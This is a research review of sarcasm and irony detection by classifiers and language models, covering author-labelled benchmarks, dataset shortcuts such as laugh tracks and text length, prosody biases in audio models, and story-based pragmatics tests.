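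Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, trained classifiers on four datasets and found that the classifiers did worse on authors' labels than on third parties' labels. This is unsurprising, since third parties usually judge the same text that the classifier sees. But in their 2025 study of sarcasm that speakers intend and observers miss, generative models matched speakers' labels better than observers' labels.

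### How well a perfect reader could do

One tweet in *iSarcasm* thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The woman who posted it explained that the writer had berated her in front of the audience. Nothing in the tweet reveals this, so a reader could understand how irony works and still take it as sincere.

*Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014) measured how often people need context to detect irony, using three students who labeled comments from six Reddit forums on politics, religion and technology. According to *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019), which reused the data, the students could ask to see earlier comments or linked pages, and the software recorded whether they did so and whether they then changed their minds. The students consistently relied on this context.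 A simple classifier that counted words tended to fail on the comments for which the students had asked for context.

Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, compared people with trained classifiers on English and Arabic posts labelled for sarcasm by the people who wrote them. Individual people did about as well as the best classifiers or slightly worse, while a majority vote among several people beat both. Some of the hardest posts were ones that needed more context.

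The same words can be sarcastic in one post and sincere in another, which limits how accurately any reader can label posts from their text alone. Suppose ten people post "i love doing laundry", and seven of them mean it sarcastically. A reader who sees only those words has to give all ten posts the same label, and can get at most seven right. For a whole dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the average, over all posts, of the share that the more common label has among posts with the same wording. Nobody knows this figure for real data, because most posts appear only once.

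Human scores are a poor estimate of the limit on a model's score. The F1 of 0.616 in *iSarcasm* comes from the majority vote of three strangers who got no feedback on their answers. A program trained on thousands of labelled tweets can learn how often a certain phrasing is sarcastic in that collection, so it might beat them without understanding any single tweet better than they do. But a model that scores well below 1 may already be close to the limit.

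### From trained classifiers to prompted models

Oprea and Magdy tested seven neural networks designed only to detect sarcasm. One, MIARN, looks for pairs of words that clash. It scored 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag but only 0.364 on tweets labelled by their authors, which was still the best result of the seven. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 290 of the 459 author-labelled tweets as sarcastic. Labelling every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.32, so MIARN had learned very little about what the tweets' authors meant. Two of the other networks did no better than that baseline.

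Researchers then moved to models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are first trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples to detect sarcasm. Large chat models do not need fine-tuning, because researchers can ask them whether a post is sarcastic.

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on six datasets, two from online debates and four from Twitter. They tested eleven large models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and several open models with around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model had to answer with a label, either without examples, with two labelled examples similar to the post, or after reasoning step by step.

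The fine-tuned models scored higher overall. RoBERTa averaged 72.5 on the six datasets (F1, times 100), against 64.5 for GPT-4 without examples. GPT-4 was the best of the large models and beat RoBERTa on three datasets, including the smaller debate set (78.7 to 69.9). On iSarcasmEval, a set of author-labelled tweets, GPT-4 scored 39.8 and RoBERTa 63.5. Two examples raised GPT-4's score there to 52.3. Adding more didn't help, and with six or eight, GPT-4's average over all the datasets fell slightly below its average without examples.

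However, the F1 scores for the two kinds of model do not seem to measure the same thing. On iSarcasmEval, the best fine-tuned model is listed with 67.1% precision, 58.3% recall and 79.5% accuracy. If that precision and recall were for the sarcastic class, its accuracy would be about 91%, because only about 38 of the 299 test tweets are sarcastic. The fine-tuned model's F1 of 64.0 is therefore probably an average over both classes, possibly from a different selection of tweets, while GPT-4's 52.3 counts only the sarcastic class. Averaged over both classes, GPT-4 would score about 69.5, higher than the fine-tuned model.

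The mismatch makes GPT-4 look better than it should on the smaller debate set. About 60% of the test posts in that set are sarcastic, so answering "sarcastic" every time would give an F1 of about 75, which is higher than RoBERTa's. Accuracy means the same thing for both kinds of model, and their accuracy scores are closer.

| Accuracy (%) | Same answer every time | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4, step by step |
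|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates, smaller set | 60 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Debates, larger set | 50 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
| iSarcasmEval | 87 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 65.9 |

GPT-4 is slightly ahead on one dataset, clearly behind on another and level on the third, where labelling every post "not sarcastic" would score higher than both models. The fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds or thousands of posts with labels from the same source, so it could learn how common sarcasm was there and what the labellers counted as sarcastic, an advantage unrelated to understanding. The averages over six datasets also give the tweets collected by Riloff and colleagues the same weight as every other set, although that test set contained only about ten sarcastic tweets.

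In one error that Zhang and colleagues discuss, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 all classified the post "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic, though its label is "not sarcastic". The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely on stock phrases like "I just love". That may be so, but many people would probably make the same guess.

### Why reasoning step by step lowered the scores

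In *SarcasmBench*, chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, lowered GPT-4's average F1 from 68.4 with examples alone to 64.7, although it usually helps models with mathematics. The open models Mistral-7B and Qwen 2-7B fell further, from 55.8 to 47.5 and from 53.1 to 39.7.

Most of GPT-4's errors on iSarcasmEval were false positives. It found 34 of the 38 sarcastic tweets without reasoning and 33 with it, but reasoning raised the number of ordinary tweets it wrongly flagged from about 58 to about 97. A model that analyses a post for sarcasm can perhaps find something incongruous in almost anything people write.

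Zhang and colleagues suggest that people grasp sarcasm intuitively and as a whole, so step-by-step reasoning does not suit the task, but their results are mixed. Adding such reasoning raised Llama 3-8B's average on the three datasets in the table above from 23.0 to 44.1, because with examples alone the model had labelled almost everything "not sarcastic".

The content of the reasoning steps also matters. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on four datasets, three of online posts and one of television dialogue. Its average macro-F1 was 67.75 when it answered directly and fell to 55.67 with general step-by-step reasoning. A prompt that focused the reasoning on contradictions, such as between what a post seems to express and what its author intends, raised the score to 70.73. The drop therefore seems more likely to come from a lack of guidance than from reasoning itself.

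Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 70.42 in the same comparison, and DC-Net, a neural network designed to separate literal from implied feeling, scored 73.11. Zhou and colleagues built a system that scored 75.05, in which several copies of GPT-4o each examine one aspect of the post, such as its rhetoric or the background knowledge it requires, and another copy gives the verdict. When the system also looked up three sarcastic and three sincere examples similar to the post, it scored 77.74. The gain was largest on tweets, where the score rose from 80.90 to 87.10. Some of that gain could come from the system learning how the people who built the dataset used the label.

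### A small model against four larger ones in Hinglish

Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, report a much larger advantage for fine-tuning. They studied Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. Their small classifier, a compressed version of BERT called DistilBERT, reached 84% accuracy, while the best results from four open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) ranged from 53% to 62%.

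Majumder and Sen took English headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, and *HuffPost*, an ordinary news site, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them into Hinglish, rather than collecting posts by Hinglish speakers. Two people checked a sample of 350 translations, and 15% were unsatisfactory. The labels carried over from the English originals, where a headline is in effect labelled sarcastic if it came from *The Onion*. A classifier can therefore do well by learning the style of *Onion* headlines.

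DistilBERT was trained on 18,760 English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones, half of them sarcastic. After the English training alone, its accuracy on the Hinglish test was 57%, below the 60% that Phi-4 reached with no examples. A further round of training raised DistilBERT's accuracy to 64% when it used English headlines and to 84% when it used Hinglish ones.

The larger models received no such training. Their prompt told them to detect sarcasm and reply with a single label, and did not mention satirical news. Without examples, Llama 3.1 scored 49.5% on a test where half the headlines were sarcastic. Its F1 of 0.34 suggests that it gave nearly all the headlines the same label. With a few examples it reached 62%, the best result of the four.

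The experiment shows that a few thousand examples of the right kind can make a small model more useful than a larger one that has not been trained for the task. It does not show that DistilBERT understands sarcasm better, or that the larger models would still perform worse after the same fine-tuning, which Majumder and Sen leave for later work. It also provides little evidence about stronger models, since Majumder and Sen used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce the dataset but did not test it as a detector.

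### Newer models, mostly on other kinds of text

Research on real posts lags well behind the newest models. Zhou and colleagues published their GPT-4o results in 2026, when that model was already old. *Focus on What You Need* (2026), an October paper on sarcasm in text paired with images, still uses Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4V for comparison. GPT-4V caught 97% of the sarcastic items, but about 41% of the items it flagged were not sarcastic. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), which uses clips from television comedy, the best model not trained on the task, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 63.1. A support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, scored 70.1. These results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do on author-labelled posts.

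More recent models have done very well on text that researchers or other models wrote for testing. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research into five categories, including praise, criticism and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99% of the time, but Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, matched them on only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts.

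Those numbers are not comparable with the ones for real tweets. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. A post received a label only if both of them and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on it, and Haman then checked the labels. This removes the ambiguous posts that make real data difficult. It also means the models were partly scored on agreement with larger models from the same families. The result does show that current cheap models can recognise sarcasm when the text makes it clear, which many of the open models in *SarcasmBench* could not do reliably.

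A test built from short stories supports the same conclusion. For *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy wrote 56 stories in two versions. Both versions ended with the same remark, but different events made it sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. On the questions about sarcasm, OpenAI's o3 was right 93.3% of the time, GPT-4 84.8% and people 91.5%. The human group was small and its members were not native speakers, so o3's lead over them means little. The stories include the events before the remark, which a lone tweet usually does not. Missing context probably explains a good part of the difference between these scores and those for real posts, but measuring how much would require testing the same models on both.

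## Shortcuts in written and spoken sarcasm datasets

The small classifier that did well on Hinglish headlines may only have learned the style of *The Onion*. That style would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset but isn't what the researchers want to measure. Shortcuts usually come from how people collect data. To get thousands of examples, they take each kind from wherever it is plentiful, so the sources differ in many ways besides the one being studied. Training reinforces any pattern that reduces a network's errors, and a newspaper's house style is easier to learn than a writer's intention.

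The usual test cannot expose shortcuts. Researchers shuffle a dataset, train a model on about 80% of it and test it on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but shuffling also spreads any shortcut evenly over both parts. Suppose 90% of the sarcastic posts in a dataset contain an exclamation mark and only 10% of the sincere ones do. A program that checks only for exclamation marks will be right 90% of the time in both training and testing. On a website where sarcastic and sincere posts are equally common and equally likely to contain exclamation marks, it will be right half the time.

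*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) gives a real example from fake-news detection. In one English dataset, all the genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Even a simple classifier based on word counts scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out articles. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, got the same score, but it was right only 50% of the time on articles from another dataset.

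### Laughter, names and emotion labels in television comedy

MUStARD++ is a set of 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms, half of them sarcastic, each with video, sound and a transcript. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, found three ways to guess its labels without understanding the joke. Canned laughter often follows the sarcastic lines and rarely follows the others. Some characters, such as Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory*, are sarcastic more often than the rest, so the speaker's name helps predict the label. The dataset also lists the emotion each speaker shows on the surface and the one underneath. These differ in 99% of the sarcastic clips and 5.3% of the others, so a rule that compares them would be right about 97% of the time. The emotion labels hardly count as evidence, though, because an annotator who records a hidden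 emotion has already decided that the speaker doesn't mean what they say.

Wang and colleagues deleted the names and emotion labels and trimmed each clip to run from its first word to its last, which cut off the laughter that followed. Without the laughter, the F1 (times 100) of SpeechPrompt v2, a model that works from sound alone, fell from 73.47 to 43.59, and its accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.03%.

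The fall in F1 exaggerates how much worse the model did without laughter. Recall dropped from 58.06% to 27.87%, and all these figures fit a test of about 120 clips in which the model identified 36 of 62 sarcastic clips with the laughter and 17 of 61 without it. It never labeled a sincere clip as sarcastic in either case. Without laughter it answered "sarcastic" much less often, and F1 heavily penalizes missed sarcastic clips. Always answering "sarcastic" would have given an F1 of about 68 but an accuracy of only 51%, compared with the model's 63% without laughter.

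Systems that also used words and images lost much less without the shortcuts, mostly between 0.5 and 3 points of F1. The thirty-point drop occurred in one model that had little input besides the soundtrack. It shows that a model can score respectably by relying on laughter, but the other systems kept most of their performance on the cleaned data.

### Text length, and a protocol for catching it

Haroon's main case is also about fake news, this time in Urdu. In a dataset called Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and genuine ones 35, because many of the genuine items are brief news dispatches. XLM-RoBERTa trained on this data reached a macro-F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. Haroon then gave it a second Urdu dataset, Notri-Fact, in which fake and genuine articles both run to about 165 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although half were genuine. Training on Notri-Fact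 and testing on Ax-to-Grind worked far better, with a macro-F1 of 0.771. (Haroon gives the macro-F1 of the failed test as 0.005, but a model that always answers "fake" on balanced data would get about 0.33. The number appears to be the F1 for genuine articles alone.)

We would expect this result from a model that had learned that long articles are fake. But the two datasets also differ in subject, with politics dominating Ax-to-Grind and a good deal of cricket and film in Notri-Fact. As a control, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and trained again. The score fell by only 0.007, which suggests that the model didn't need the extra length to do well. However, the cut leaves much of the length cue in place, because the average genuine article has only 35 words and an article that reaches the 50-word limit is still more likely to be fake.

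From this Haroon draws a protocol with three parts:

1. Score the model on held-out examples from its own dataset.
2. Score it, without further training, on at least one dataset from a different source.
3. Repeat the test with length controlled, to see how much of the score depended on it.

Haroon also recommends comparing the average length of each class before training, testing transfer in both directions, and checking whether the model gives nearly everything the same label. The last check takes little effort and would have exposed the Urdu failure immediately.

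The evidence that sarcasm detectors use length is weaker. In a set of 4,601 tweets, ironic tweets average 13.8 words and the others 13.7, so length doesn't help tell them apart. Length is a mild cue in a set of 9,386 forum posts, where sarcastic posts average 42 words and sincere ones 56. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.642 on the tweets when trained on the forum posts and 0.688 when trained on tweets, so most of what it learned from the forum seems to have carried over. Haroon reports that performance collapsed when training on tweets and testing on forum posts, but elsewhere in the paper attributes the missing result to a technical error, so it can't count as evidence.

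### Sarcasm written by machines

Researchers who want clear examples of sarcasm now often have a language model write them. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models reached near-perfect accuracy on synthetic sarcasm but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm from people. They attribute the gap to low entropy, a statistical signature of generated text.

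Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next word. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits. A language model tends to write words to which it assigns a high probability, so its text is usually more predictable than a person's, and a detector can learn to respond to this.

Mahato and colleagues combined an analysis of entropy with causal intervention and a study of the geometry of hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point, so researchers can see which texts end up close together. Because a network may register a property of a text without using it, causal intervention changes a suspected cause and checks whether the answer changes too. From the three kinds of evidence, Mahato and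 colleagues conclude that the models responded to the signature of generated text and did not detect the cues irony depends on.

How a text's predictability reveals its label depends on how the dataset was made. If a model wrote the sarcastic examples and people wrote the sincere ones, a classifier can tell them apart just by detecting machine-written text. If a model wrote both, predictability separates them only if the model's sarcasm is more formulaic than its sincere writing.

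Missing context and disputed labels also make human-written sarcasm harder to detect, but they don't easily explain a fall to chance. The strangers who judged tweets for *iSarcasm* did clearly better than chance, as did GPT-4 on a balanced set of debate posts. The fall is still a good reason to distrust high scores on machine-written posts until someone has tested the same models on posts by people.

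### Whether prompted models inherit the problem

A model trained on a flawed dataset can learn the flaw, for example that laughter or a certain character's name goes with the label "sarcastic". A general model that is only prompted has not trained on the dataset's labels, unless the benchmark leaked into its training text, so it has had no chance to learn these associations. The comparison by Wang and colleagues supports this. On the cleaned version of MUStARD++, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 71.74 to 75.19 (roughly 67% to 72% accuracy), and Gemini 2.5's rose from 72.20 to 73.73. Wang and colleagues suggest that the characters' names had distracted the models. Whatever the reason, the collapse of SpeechPrompt v2 is little evidence of how GPT-4o was getting its answers.

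Prompted models already have assumptions, such as that people laugh at jokes, and a flawed dataset can reward those too. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two open models that accept audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, without training them on sarcasm. They used software to remove audience laughter and background noise from sitcom and stand-up clips. With the cleaned audio, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more sarcasm, and their F1 scores generally fell, most of all on the English clips. The software also changes the voices slightly, so the missing laughter may not fully explain these results.

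Guo and colleagues found that models judging irony in written stories rely on a conflict between a remark and its context. This cue is more general than a sitcom's laughter track and often gives the right answer, so cleaning one dataset won't stop models from using it.

### What sarcasm sounds like

Transcripts leave out prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and quality of a voice. Speakers use it to show that they don't mean their words. In the earlier research that Chen and colleagues review, slower speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages. Pitch is much less dependable. Some studies of English found that sarcastic speakers lower their average pitch, while others found that they raise it, and two studies of Cantonese disagree in the same way. Mandarin speakers also signal sarcasm with a creaky voice. Despite these inconsistencies, listeners can recognise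 sarcasm from the voice alone, even from the opening of an utterance, before they hear any revealing word.

Chen and colleagues measured 66 vocal features in MUStARD++ and in 2,705 clips of Chinese stand-up comedy. They expressed each difference between sarcastic and sincere clips as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread. The sarcastic Chinese clips had more total pausing (0.80), longer utterances (0.76) and more rises and falls in pitch (about 0.74). The sarcastic English clips had higher peaks of loudness (0.47), lower pitch (−0.40) and longer utterances (0.32).

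None of these cues would reliably identify sarcasm alone. If the values follow a bell curve, someone who heard one sarcastic and one sincere Chinese clip and picked the one with more pausing as sarcastic would be right about 71% of the time. Using loudness to choose between English clips would give the right answer about 63% of the time.

The Chinese cues also overlap, because a longer clip tends to contain more pauses and more rises and falls in pitch. The sarcastic clips also had more sound onsets, which roughly track syllables, so they seem to be longer partly because the comedians said more. That would make the extra length the kind of cue Haroon warns about, rather than a sign of slower speech. Since both datasets consist of television performances, neither is a reliable guide to how people sound when they are sarcastic in everyday conversation.

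### How well audio-capable models do

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, different parts of the same clips. The table shows its macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| What the model received | English sitcoms | Chinese stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| Sound | 58.6 | 56.3 |
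| Transcript and sound | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Transcript, sound and video frames | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| All three, after fine-tuning | 70.1 | 80.3 |

Random guessing would score about 50, so the model was not far above chance without training. The "sound" row doesn't isolate prosody, because the model can also understand the spoken words.

Sound changed the kind of mistakes the model made more than the number. When Li and colleagues added sound to the transcripts of the Chinese clips, the model detected 34 sarcastic clips it had missed but wrongly flagged 43 sincere ones it had got right. On the English clips, it detected 23 more sarcastic clips and added 11 false alarms. The overall change was not statistically significant on either set, but on the Chinese set the fall in misses and the rise in false alarms were each significant.

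Fine-tuning helped a great deal, especially on the Chinese clips, though some of that gain could again come from cues particular to the dataset. *SarcasmReasoner*, which starts from the same Qwen model, tries to improve the model's reasons as well as its answers. It notes that such models sometimes justify a verdict, even a correct one, by citing a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't in the clip. Its training therefore rewards both right answers and evidence that a second model judges to be present. Macro-F1 rose from about 55 to 72.13 on the English clips and from about 52 to 77.09 on the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues got higher starting scores from the same model before fine-tuning, so part of the reported gain may depend on the prompt and the choice of test clips.

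People seem to rely on the voice more than models do when judging sarcasm. In *MuSaG* (2025), a collection of sarcastic and sincere statements from German television, human annotators relied heavily on audio, while the nine models tested did best with text.

### Raised pitch and irregular pauses

Chen and colleagues tested what the models were responding to in a voice by comparing five versions of each clip: the transcript, the full speech, the speech with everything above 300 hertz filtered out, and the transcript paired with each kind of speech. The filter keeps the melody and rhythm but makes the words almost unrecoverable. Given only the filtered speech, Qwen3-Omni hardly ever answered "sarcastic", and neither model could reliably tell sarcastic clips from non-sarcastic ones.

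Adding the full speech to a transcript made Qwen3-Omni much more likely to label a clip sarcastic. False alarms rose by 9.8% of all English clips and 8.6% of all Chinese clips, while misses fell by 7.5% and 9.7%. The drop in misses means that the model caught more sarcasm, although Chen and colleagues summarise the result as more false alarms with no improvement in catching it. On the English clips, the added false alarms outnumbered the misses avoided. Qwen2.5-Omni showed a similar shift in Chinese and almost none in English.

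Qwen3-Omni labeled a character's sincere line, "You had no relationship!!", as sarcastic. In its written reasoning, the model described a high-pitched, drawn-out tone that contradicted the words. Across many such errors, the wrongly flagged clips had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than sincere clips the model classified correctly. But the sarcastic English clips were lower in pitch, so high pitch should have counted against sarcasm. Chen and colleagues call this pattern a stereotype of expressive speech, in which the model treats a lively voice as sarcastic.

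To test whether these features caused the errors, they took other sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones) and lengthened existing pauses. The models then called 19 to 41% of the Chinese clips and 34 to 61% of the English ones sarcastic, depending on the model and the kind of sound. Making the opposite changes to wrongly flagged clips corrected 30 to 56% of them. The alterations were designed around the Qwen models' errors, but they also changed 5 to 17% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash, Google's closed model.

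The experiment is good evidence that pitch and pauses influence these models, but the percentages are hard to interpret. All the sincere clips were correctly classified before they were altered, so any disturbance could only add errors, and the altered English clips also scored somewhat lower on an automatic measure of sound quality. Altering a feature that should not matter by a similar amount would show how many answers change simply because the audio was disturbed. Playing the altered clips to people would show whether they sound sarcastic. Earlier experiments found that listeners judge speech more sarcastic when its pitch and duration change in certain ways, so some of the altered clips may really have sounded sarcastic, in which case the models would have classified them as a person would.

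In the part of the Qwen models that processes audio, the wrongly flagged clips already lay between the sincere and the sarcastic ones, so the confusion begins as the models register the sound. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found a different weakness in four audio models, using sentences spoken as questions or statements, or with different emotions. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could read the correct category from the model's late internal states. Yet in seven of the eleven, the model's answers relied less on the voice than on a written description of the tone. Peng and Nuchged did not test sarcasm, which listeners must also judge from the words and the situation, because an amused voice can accompany a sincere remark as easily as a sarcastic one.

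## Interpreting irony in short stories and dialogue

A written story can describe the situation that a single tweet leaves out, and the reader doesn't have to judge a tone of voice. Psychologists have long tested people with such stories, and researchers now give similar ones to language models. A typical item has a scene of one to three sentences, a remark by one of the characters, a question about what the character meant, and four possible answers.

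### What the wrong answers reveal

In one item used by Hu and colleagues, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back seat of the car during a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The table paraphrases the four answers.

| What did the father want to convey? | Type of answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't want to hear his children argue | Correct | The reader noticed the irony |
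| He enjoys hearing them fight | Literal | The reader followed the story but took the remark at face value |
| The air conditioning is keeping them cool | Distractor linked to the scene | The reader connected "pleasant" with cars and ignored the quarrel |
| He has remembered his wife's birthday | Unrelated distractor | The reader was guessing |

A reader's choice of wrong answer shows whether they missed the irony or did not follow the scene at all. But the correct answer is so general that a reader can choose it without deciding whether the father is mocking his own hopes for a peaceful holiday or telling the children to stop.

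### Models from 2022

Hu and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their seven tasks, each with 20 to 40 items, covered irony, polite lies, indirect requests, breaches of Grice's maxims, metaphors, jokes that lacked a punchline, and pairs of sentences that might or might not form a coherent story. The researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the choices of 374 people.

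The smallest models did no better than chance, and accuracy rose sharply above about a billion parameters. The largest models came close to people on some tasks but were weakest on humour, irony and conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In these three tasks, Hu and colleagues note, a speaker does something the listener doesn't expect, and they suggest that models may lack some of the social expectations involved.

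People mostly chose the correct answer, occasionally the literal one and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 followed the same pattern but chose the literal answer more often. So when it missed the speaker's point, it had usually still understood the words and the scene.

Hu and colleagues then removed the story, leaving the remark, the question and the answers, and gave these shortened items to 30 people and the three best models. Accuracy fell most on irony for both people and models. Without the story's quarrel, a reader can't know whether "it is so pleasant here" is sincere. The fall also shows that the answers alone did not reveal which one was correct. Accuracy fell less on indirect requests, since "I am getting cold" suggests a request in almost any setting.

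In another test, Hu and colleagues shuffled the story's sentences, or all its words, and left the question and answers intact. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, though notably not on metaphor. A model may therefore be able to pick the ironic meaning from words like "fighting" and "pleasant" without working out who said what to whom. Hu and colleagues expect scrambled words to disrupt people's answers, but they did not test this. A person who saw those two words above four intact answers might also guess correctly.

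Another weakness of the irony set is that the speaker is ironic in all 25 scenes, so a reader who always rejected the literal answer would never lose a point for doing so. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues fixed this by adding a sincere version of each scene.

### GPT-4 and the reluctance to commit

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) also used both ironic and sincere remarks. They shortened 12 stories from an eye-tracking experiment and asked whether the speaker in each one believed the remark. Unlike the study's other tests, these stories were not publicly available, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. They tested each model in 15 separate chats, with open-ended answers, and gave the same test to 50 people.

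GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the people, though by a small margin. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored lower. GPT-3.5 judged every sincere remark correctly but missed some ironic ones, mostly early in a chat. Perhaps the first few stories primed it to detect irony in later ones. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both kinds of remark, so it had trouble telling them apart.

In a later study, *Understanding ironic utterances*, Wen and Tian (2025) report that people and GPT-4o had perfect scores on situational irony, in which events turn out contrary to expectation, and on irony in pictures. However, they observed significant difficulties with ironic remarks. They concluded that GPT-4o relied mainly on breaches of Grice's maxim of Quality and on the relationship between the characters, which is consistent with looking for a clash between words and facts.

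GPT-4 did worse than people on only one test in Strachan's study, the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt, but it often answered that it was unclear from the story what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

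Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. GPT-4 now gave the expected answer every time. It had scored low because it would not commit to an answer the story leaves open, possibly as a result of training meant to stop it making things up. LLaMA2-70B had done better than people on the original question, but further tests with altered stories suggested that it was biased towards answering that speakers don't know things. Multiple-choice items like those of Hu and colleagues force a model to choose, so they would not reveal GPT-4's tendency to avoid committing.

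The study also gives a reason to test people on every new version of a task. In the classic false-belief task, a character puts an object away and leaves, and someone else moves it. The models and almost all the people correctly answered that the character would look in the old place. Models often fail altered versions of the story, such as one with transparent containers, and critics have taken this as a sign that the models only recognise the familiar plot. Strachan and colleagues gave such altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of them too.

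### From written scenes to television dialogue

The stories in these tests are brief and written to make a single point. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) criticises the items used by Hu and colleagues as simpler than real conversation and too thin in context. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, compared such items with dialogue from television, in English and Mandarin Chinese. Their test has 1,886 multiple-choice questions, 943 in each language, which come from three sources:

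- **Constructed scenes (165 per language).** The English scenes are the ones Hu and colleagues used, minus five jokes whose puns would not work in Chinese. Language models drafted Chinese versions with local names and expressions, and people chose among the drafts and revised them.
- **Short exchanges (718 per language).** Someone asks a question such as "Are you a morning person?", and the reply, "I'm more of a night owl", implies yes or no.
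- **Television dialogue (60 per language).** The English scenes come from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese ones from the comedy *My Own Swordsman*. Humour, irony and breached maxims have 20 items each.

In one television item, a friend suggests a massage to a man with a stiff neck, who replies, "I relish the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil." The literal answer is that he is keen to have a massage. The quarrel in the father's car makes the irony there obvious, but no earlier event contradicts this man's words, so the reader has to notice how unappealing he makes a massage sound.

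Cao and colleagues tested eight models with three wordings of each instruction. The models had to reply with only the number of their chosen answer, and the researchers switched off or minimised any built-in reasoning. Averaged over humour, irony and maxims, every model did worse on television dialogue than on constructed scenes, in both languages. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the television items, and most models did worse than they did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the television items for four of the models and for all eight together.

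| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |
| Average of all eight models | 42 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 52 | 49 |

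Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash is a clear exception to the general result. It did better than the native speakers on all three English tasks and on Chinese humour and irony, and was about level with them on Chinese maxims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the native speakers on English irony and did better than them on Chinese humour. The averages are low because half the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer and the three Llama models are from 2024. None of the eight models is from OpenAI or Anthropic.

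For irony, the drop from constructed scenes to dialogue also varies by model. The average score fell from 66% to 54% in English and from 66% to 52% in Chinese, but Gemini fell only from 97% to 95% in English and from 96% to 95% in Chinese. DeepSeek improved from 80% to 85% in English, and Qwen3-32B from 76% to 85% in Chinese. Each task had 20 television items, so one item is worth five percentage points and small changes mean little. The overall decline was statistically significant, but these results don't suggest that dialogue makes irony much harder for the best model.

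Cao and colleagues argue that the decline can't be due only to harder questions, because native speakers did better than most models on the same dialogue. But they have no human scores for the constructed scenes. People may find television dialogue harder as well, and most models may trail them by about as much on both. Showing that dialogue is a special problem for models would require measuring how much people's scores fall too.

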